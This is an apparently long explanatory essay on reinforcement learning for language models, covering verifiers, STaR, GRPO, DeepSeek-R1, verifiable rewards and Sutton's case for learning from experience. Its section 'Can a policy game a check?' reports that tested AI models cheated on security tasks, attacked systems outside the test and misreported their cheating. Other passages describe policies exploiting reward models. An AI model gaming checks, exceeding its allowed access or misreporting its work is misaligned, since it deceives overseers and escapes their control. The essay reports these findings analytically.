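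Karpathy still considered human feedback useful, mainly because people can choose a good poem more easily than they can write one. But he thought nobody had yet convincingly applied "actual RL" to a language model at scale in an open domain, because real rewards are hard to define there. He asked how one would score a summary, a joke, an answer about a failed software installation, or Java code rewritten in Python. The rewritten code is easier to score than the others, since a computer can run the same tests on both versions. The following month OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

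### A network that judges solutions

Researchers had been working towards this for three years, mostly in mathematics, where numerical answers can be checked against an answer key. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used answer keys to train a model to judge solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on written solutions. A fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

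With enough training problems, the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A 6-billion-parameter model also did better when it wrote out its steps, solving 20.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 5.2 per cent when the team fine-tuned it to give only the answer.

Although the labels came from an answer key, the verifier was still a learned judge and had the usual weakness of one. Its choices improved as the number of solutions rose to about 400, then got worse, apparently because a larger set was more likely to contain a bad solution that fooled it. Cobbe and colleagues also used the verifier only to choose among solutions, so the model that wrote them never learned from its scores. (In later work, "verifier" often means the program that compares an answer with the key, with no network involved.)

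### Training on the model's own successes

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the answer key to improve the model that writes the solutions. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and asked it to reason through a large set of questions. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the new model attempt the questions again. They repeated this until the results stopped improving.

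Each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations that the model wrote itself. It is also close to REINFORCE. If $\hat r$ is the reasoning the model samples, $\hat y$ its answer and $y$ the correct one, the policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0 is

$$\nabla J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\;\nabla \log p(\hat y, \hat r \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts contribute nothing, just as if a program had filtered them out. STaR differs from the formula by using the model's most likely attempt instead of a random one and making several updates from the same attempts.

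A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this gradient. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to such questions as a hint and asked it to reason towards that answer. They then deleted the hint and trained on the reasoning as though the model had produced it unaided. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint gives the answer, a grocery cart.

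On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent when fine-tuned to answer directly. STaR reached 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them, nearly matching a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score only from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent.

The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds by reasoning, so it did not work with GPT-2, even on addition. It also needs questions whose answers are hard to guess, because the filter keeps any reasoning that precedes a correct answer, and random guessing is right one time in five on CommonsenseQA. Sampling more varied attempts made the models worse because it produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, which the models then learned from.

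### Scoring the answer or the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how often a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and had people check the steps of 200 correct answers from each version. In the versions below, the model answered each question 96 times, and the team chose the final solution either by majority vote or with a reward model trained on the answer key.

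| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement from final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement from final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers used only five worked examples but produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating thousands of human solutions. However, the reasoning behind those answers was faulty more often. The figures for faulty steps are noisy because the people checking them often disagreed. The estimate in the last row ranges from 2 to 23 per cent, depending on whether both checkers or only one had to find an error.

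Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on human judgements of each step. They got their lowest rates of faulty reasoning by combining imitation of human solutions with either this reward model or one trained only on final answers. The final-answer reward model's predictions even agreed more closely with the human judgements of steps than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. This may be because a network can recognise a sound step more easily than an answer that is right by luck.

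*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for judging steps. The team used a base version of GPT-4, harder competition problems from the MATH collection, and far more human work. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. To avoid labelling obvious mistakes, the team selected incorrect solutions that its current reward model rated highly. The finished reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A solution with ten steps at 95 per cent each therefore scored about 60 per cent.

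Using this score to choose among many solutions gave correct answers to 78.2 per cent of the problems in a 500-problem test. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, step scoring got 72.9 per cent right, final-answer scoring 63.8 per cent, and a majority vote 61.3 per cent. Because the two reward models were trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Step scoring again did clearly better than final-answer scoring.

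By 2023, step labels looked like the better source of reward. But Lightman's team had deliberately not used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. A reward model can be good at choosing among solutions from a fixed model and still become unreliable once a policy is trained to maximise its scores, as Stiennon and colleagues had shown in their summarising experiments.

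### Group relative policy optimisation

The next advance was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that needed less computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This training raised the model's score on GSM8K from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent and on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GRPO can use any kind of score as the reward, but DeepSeekMath still used a learned reward model.

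GRPO replaces PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy, with an average. The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes its advantage $A_i$, which measures how far its reward $r_i$ is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

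Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model answers the primes question eight times and gets the right answer, 77, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has $-0.25/0.43$, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. Training then makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely.

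Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to unusual results. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer's advantage is +0.38 and the wrong one's is −2.65.

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong, because every reward equals the mean of 0. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such a group provides no information about which answers to prefer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that discards these groups. If the model answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer only about 15 per cent of the time. Nearly all the learning therefore comes from questions that the model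 solves sometimes but not always.

The trainer uses the advantages to give token $t$ of answer $i$ the value

$$m_{i,t} \;=\; \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

It averages these values over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers, and maximises the result, usually minus a KL penalty. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. The clip function keeps it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer gains nothing further once it is 20 per cent more likely than before, which stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

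Because GRPO averages over each answer's tokens first, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight. Several later versions, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), also drop the KL penalty to let the model explore more freely.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. DeepSeek also argues that when chains of thought are long, it is particularly hard for a value network to predict the outcome from a partial answer, because the model may later correct a mistake.

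In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in its report on Tülu 3. This open model was trained using programs that checked its answers to math problems and whether it had followed precise instructions. OpenAI had already released o1-preview but had not published the algorithm or reward used to train it, so outsiders could only guess how much of o1's success came from checked answers.

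### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January, describes DeepSeek's method in detail and reports on two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, comes closer to Karpathy's "actual RL". DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. A template instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for following the template, but no part that scored the reasoning itself.

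Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 updates. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (DeepSeek's first preprint put the final figure at 71.0 per cent.) Taking a majority vote over several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The run cost about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour per processor, excluding the base model's pretraining.

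The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek says this behaviour emerged without anyone teaching it. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about update 8,000. At update 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they credit this change with a jump in both length and accuracy. The new limit, as well as the reward, may therefore have contributed to the sudden spread of "wait".

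R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6 per cent on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 58.6 per cent for the base model. The reward measured neither readability nor instruction-following, so training did not encourage the model to preserve them.

### The full R1 pipeline

To fix these faults, DeepSeek alternated between demonstrations and reinforcement learning in four stages:

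1. The developers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and the developers fine-tuned the base model on the result.
2. They applied GRPO with checked answers, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a smaller test, this reward slightly lowered coding scores, but it kept the reasoning in one language.
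3. They sampled many solutions from this model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection.
4. They ran 1,700 more updates of reinforcement learning. Checked answers supplied the reward for reasoning, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general requests.

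| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage made the model easier to use but much worse at mathematics, and rewarding correct answers then restored most of that ability. Preference rewards, added at the end, accounted for much of the improvement on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 per cent against 88.1) and slightly lower on graduate-level science questions.

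DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 updates. When it trained for longer against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming competitions fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) similarly explains the order of the stages by arguing that learned rewards are safe to introduce only once training on checked answers has made the reasoning solid.

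R1 roughly matched the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2, while on the graduate-level science questions R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7. R1 is unlikely to have simply memorised the 2024 AIME, because it also scored 75 per cent on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training; o1 scored 80. R1 used under 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. Extra computing at answer time was not enough by itself, since taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised the 2024 AIME score of GPT-4o, which had no such training, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

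In the same week, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5, which got similar results with equally simple training. The training also rewarded final answers and used no value network, step-level reward model or tree search. Two teams had now reached about the level of o1 without the more complex methods that many researchers had expected reasoning to need.

### Why step scores and tree search failed

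DeepSeek first tried step-level reward models, which ran into three problems. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step was correct was also hard, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive at scale. Finally, the policy learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model needed extra computing. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that step scores, though they help with credit assignment, can lead a policy to exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better.

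Lightman's result and DeepSeek's failure are compatible. Lightman's team used a reward model only to choose among solutions that the language model had already written. A policy that learns from a reward model's scores over millions of attempts has far more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

DeepSeek also tried tree search, which AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can, so the developers limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, and it tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value network to estimate which partial solutions were promising, and they could not train a good enough one. DeepSeek warned that these failures do not prove that either approach is hopeless.

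### Tools and longer tasks

R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine. DeepSeek had also applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering, because running the tests for each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, R1 fixed 49.2 per cent and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 fixed 42.0, a much smaller gap than in mathematics.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which avoids running slow tests by rewarding a model for writing a patch that resembles the one human programmers wrote. A medium-sized model trained this way with GRPO reached 41.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing text is fast but a weaker check than a test, since a patch that fixes the bug in a different way may score badly.

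Training a model to use tools needs few changes to the method. The model writes a request, for example a short program that adds up the primes below 20. A computer runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The trainer scores the answer and applies the advantage to the tokens the model wrote, including its requests. AgentMath and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) train models that call tools to solve math problems, using much the same group-relative formula as R1. In the second, a rule-based program still scores each complete attempt.

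Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. An agent that repairs a program may read files, edit code and run tests dozens of times before it receives a single score. It is also often unclear whether an individual action was right, which is a problem for step-level reward models too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with a program instead of a learned judge. Every operation declares the types of input it accepts and output it produces, and the program checks that these match, which catches malformed steps without human labels. These checks don't detect well-formed steps that are poor choices, so they supply only part of the missing information.

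In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback.

### Can a policy game a check?

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* says that RLVR stops models from gaming the reward for final outcomes, as they can with learned reward models. This is true of one kind of gaming. A program that compares a number with an answer key won't give nonsense a high score, as a neural network might. Checking is even better for proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check every step.

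Most checks cover much less than that. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Tests for code cover only certain inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others. The policy learns to produce whatever passes these checks, which only approximate success.

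Agents have more ways to exploit the difference, because they can act on the system that contains the check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave leading models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. A program can verify a flag exactly, as it can a number. But models also obtained flags in ways the rules prohibited. The Decoder reports that they searched for solutions online, probed the evaluation software for answers, and attacked systems outside the test, including the one the model was running on.

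AISI ran 475 tests on each model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way developers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

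These tests show that an exact check on the result does not protect against cheating along the way. Because they tested finished models, they do not prove that checked rewards taught the models to cheat. But if a developer trained a model on the same tasks and rewarded every flag, the model would become more likely to repeat any shortcut that went undetected. AISI also found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on how capable it is. This suggests developers can at least partly fix the problem by closing off shortcuts, monitoring what the agent does, and penalising violations as well as rewarding results.

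### Rubrics where no exact check exists

Few requests to an assistant have an answer key. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where scoring an answer means judging clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. Developers can make such a task more checkable by writing a rubric. A rubric for this question might give three points for defining opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up, two for a suitable example, and one for staying under 200 words. A program can count the words, and a second language model judges the other two criteria. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns four points out of six, or a reward of 0.67, which GRPO can use like any other score.

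A judge can answer a question such as "does the answer give an example?" more consistently than "which answer is better?", and partial credit distinguishes between answers that would all fail a stricter test. But the judge is still a learned model that the policy can exploit. An irrelevant example might earn the two points, and an answer gets no credit for qualities that the written criteria leave out.

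DeepSeek found that a language model could judge responses reliably when it had a reference answer and the response was no longer than a sentence. Its judgments were much less reliable for long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of taste. For such tasks, DeepSeek therefore relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates, about the point where Karpathy had said that training on human feedback has to stop.

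## The case for learning from experience instead of from people

Every method described so far starts with a model that imitates human text, and people also supply the ratings, rubrics and answer keys. Richard Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. The award was announced in 2025, as reasoning models were making the subject fashionable again. The two had done their work in an older field, where programs learned by acting and had no text to copy. Sutton also helped invent policy gradients, which developers of reasoning models now apply to models that first learned by imitating text, the starting point he rejects.

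### Sutton's premises

Sutton explained his reasons in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* in 2025. The premises came up in no particular order, but together they make this argument:

1. A language model learns what people said in various situations. It can therefore predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.
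3. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no way to check what the model has learned.
4. When something unexpected happens, the model does not change.
5. The world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it must keep learning as it works.
6. A language model is therefore a poor foundation for such an agent.

Patel objected that next-token training is precisely a matter of predicting something and then correcting the error. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model ought to say, not what the world does in response. During pretraining, a base model reads many replies to other people's questions and results of other people's experiments, though it never asks a question or runs an experiment itself. Knowing what followed from those questions and experiments is surely some knowledge of what will happen, so the first premise seems too strong.

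The premise that language models lack goals is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning does give a model a goal. Patel gave the example of a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. If a reward can give a language model a goal in mathematics, then the lack of a goal in pretraining is a reason to train the model further rather than to avoid pretraining.

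In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton also argues from history that methods which improve with more computing, such as search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. He sees language models as an example of both, since they use enormous amounts of computing but depend on a finite supply of human text. A developer could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. In practice, he says, people get locked into the first approach and lose to those who never took it, though he admits he is speculating about why. His view fits AlphaZero, which needed no human games, but not translation and web tasks, where untrained policies made no progress.

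In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton also points out that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move the muscles that pronounce it. No animal gets examples of the right muscle movements, so he thinks no animal learns by supervised learning. Patel had offered a counterexample from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Arctic hunters learn to catch and prepare seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to trial and error.

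The point about muscles is sound, but it does not apply to text. Documents consist of tokens, which are what a language model has to produce, so they give the model the examples that an animal lacks. Evolution never used such examples, but that is weak evidence that engineers shouldn't.

### Where the information would come from

Patel also asked whether a reward contains enough information to learn from, which was LeCun's objection in the cake analogy. Sutton agreed that the reward is a small part of what an agent learns from. His agent would have a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action leads to. It would learn that model from everything it senses, by predicting what will happen and comparing the prediction with the result. So Sutton's agent, like LeCun's, would get most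 of its information from prediction, but unlike a base model, it would predict the results of its own actions.

Sutton uses the term "big world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is too large to learn in advance. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To produce artificial training data for it, a developer would first need experts who understood how such a drone should fly. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. The interviewer replied that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator when it differs from the road, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator.

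This is a reason to keep learning after pretraining, but it doesn't show that pretraining does harm. Javed agrees that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and mainly objects that they don't let the model learn afterwards.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton make a more moderate case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. An agent that learns from its own experience produces new data, which gets better as the agent does.

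They propose four changes. Agents would have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, so a language tutor could adapt to a student over years. The agents would act through sensors, programs and laboratory equipment as well as text. They would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and might find ways of thinking more efficient than human language. Their rewards would depend on the actual results of their actions instead of an expert's prediction of those results.

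That last change is the most relevant to the history of human feedback. A rater who compares two exercise plans is guessing at their effects, so an agent trained on those ratings cannot discover a good plan that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating prejudgement. They would rather base the reward on the user's resting heart rate, or on the user's own report of feeling tired after exercise. People can therefore still supply the reward, as long as they report effects that have already occurred.

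A single measurement would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines many measurements into one reward and adapts to each user. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters of this reward network, $r_\phi$ for the reward it gives, and $U$ for the user's satisfaction, their proposal amounts to

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

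where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at time $t$. The agent learns to maximise the measured reward, and the user's satisfaction determines what the reward measures. Suppose a tutor earns reward from Spanish exam results, and the student passes the exams but still can't order lunch in Madrid. The student's complaint would change $\phi$ to give conversation more weight.

This scheme uses much less human judgement than rating every answer, but it still has the problems of human judgement. Users can be satisfied for bad reasons, as the research on sycophancy shows, and an exam result is a proxy that a policy can exploit. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such problems and correct the reward, but they say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

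Real consequences are also slow to arrive. A student who takes an exam every month produces 12 results a year, while R1-Zero learned from millions of scored attempts. Frequent measurements and a good model of the world would narrow this gap. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in the delay, since it may naturally limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

Their early examples of the new era are less radical than the essay's title. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, generated a hundred million formal proofs by reinforcement learning, but it started from about a hundred thousand human ones. DeepSeek's work on R1, the other example, started from a pretrained base model. The essay also describes present technology, with the right algorithms, as a powerful enough foundation. A developer could accept all of this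 and still begin with a language model. Sutton has taken a stricter position on his own. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that by July 2026 he was calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy answered Sutton later in 2025, in his own interview with Patel. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Evolution built in most of the ability. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet, which also gives it a lot of built-in knowledge and ability. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He thinks the resulting model is more like a ghost than an animal because it began by imitating people's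 documents, but it gives reinforcement learning a starting point.

Patel objected to the comparison because human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy accepted much of this. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from the text in front of it. He would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely on the facts too heavily and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

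Karpathy therefore shares some of Sutton's worry about human knowledge, but he thinks the useful procedures come from the same imitation, so developers can't simply skip it. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual work, as opposed to physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. If he is right, the way animals learn is weak evidence for either side.

### One score for every step

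Karpathy told Patel that today's reinforcement learning is terrible, although everything else, including imitation alone, is much worse. He objects that training takes one score from the end of an attempt and applies it to every step.

Suppose a model working on the primes question counts 1 as a prime, reaches 78, notices the mistake, starts again and gets 77. If other answers in its group are wrong, GRPO makes every token in this one more likely, including those where the model counted 1 as a prime. Averaging over many attempts will eventually correct this, but it wastes a lot of computation. A person who reviewed the working would see at once which step was wrong.

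The older field has had a remedy since the 1980s, and Sutton described it to Patel. Temporal difference learning trains a value function $V(s)$ to predict the future reward from situation $s$, and scores each step by how much the prediction changes:

$$\delta_t \;=\; r_{t+1} + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is any immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number, at most 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. In chess the only reward comes at the end. But if taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, then with $\gamma = 1$ the move earns +0.1 at once. Sutton applies the same reasoning to a company founder, who may wait ten years for the money but can tell along the way whether success is becoming more likely.

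A good value function would lower its prediction when the model counted 1 as a prime and raise it when the model noticed the mistake, so each step would get the credit it deserved. PPO's value network is meant to do this, but DeepSeek dropped it, partly because the outcome of a long chain of thought is so hard to predict. Value functions have long been an answer to Karpathy's complaint in principle, but the field lacks one accurate enough for long reasoning.

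### Models that stop learning

Jerry Tworek, who led the work on the reasoning models o1 and o3, has also come to think that such models are missing something basic. He left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years. In his farewell letter, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), he said he wanted to explore kinds of research that are hard to do at OpenAI. The newspaper also cites a *Wired* report that Tworek had struggled to get resources for new projects and disagreed with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the direction of research.

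Tworek's main objection is that a model that fails has no very good way to update its internal knowledge, as The Decoder reports in *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. Tworek would not call a system generally intelligent until it could work its way out of difficulties. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model after failures, but only during training. A model in use may notice an error and try another approach, but its parameters stay the same, and the lesson is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it as text.

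Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning, The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports. Tworek therefore agrees with Sutton about static models but does not share Sutton's confidence that reinforcement learning is the answer.

One solution is to keep updating the parameters while people use the model, but training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that Cursor, which makes programming software, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its code-completion model on a large batch at once. This method doesn't help someone who wants to teach a single copy of a model something specific.

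Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with two changes. Ordinary gradient descent moves every weight $w_i$ (a parameter on a connection) by the same multiple of its gradient. Sutton would give each weight its own step size $\alpha_i$, and have the network learn that too:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i - \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where $L$ is the error on the new example. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change. The other change, called continual backpropagation, regularly adds new units with random weights, because a network uses up its initial variety as it trains and then finds it harder to learn. Javed doesn't think developers could apply these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything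 else.

Others expect continual learning to be easier to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there was some evidence that the problem is less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution within the year.

### Results and proposals in late 2026

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. Its first research post presents NetworkIDBD, a neural version of Sutton's older algorithm for learning separate step sizes. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in a noisy stream of data, while standard gradient descent learned the noise too. The tests covered only one component, which is still far from an agent that could compete with a language model.

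The rest of the design is still a proposal. In *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Sutton described an agent that would invent its own abstractions, set itself small tasks based on them, learn to do those tasks, and plan with what it had learned. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there was probably a counterexample. MuZero, from Silver's group at DeepMind, is a good one, since it learned such models and planned with them in board games and Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

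Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects computing to become twice as efficient every 18 months, or about a hundred times more efficient in ten years. Such an agent running on 2,000 watts today would then need only about 20, but nobody has built one. Javed also warns that results will get worse before they get better, and says that large companies cannot accept this because they have products to sell. He may be right, but then outsiders could learn very little from poor early results about whether the approach works.

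In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. This is a reasonable criticism of a model trained only to imitate, but it does not apply to mathematics, where a program can evaluate the outputs. Silver and Sutton had themselves praised AlphaProof for solving new problems this way.

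Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and later hired several of Silver's former colleagues, three of whom had worked on DeepMind's StarCraft program. NVIDIA is helping the company build computing infrastructure for reinforcement learning. According to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), Silver wants to extend AlphaZero's approach to general knowledge, without large collections of human data. The company had no established product when it raised the money, and it has since announced more about staff and partners than about research results. AlphaZero got early wins by playing against itself, but an untrained agent seeking general knowledge has no evenly matched opponent, so the company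 will need a substitute for those wins.

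## Why reinforcement learning began to work

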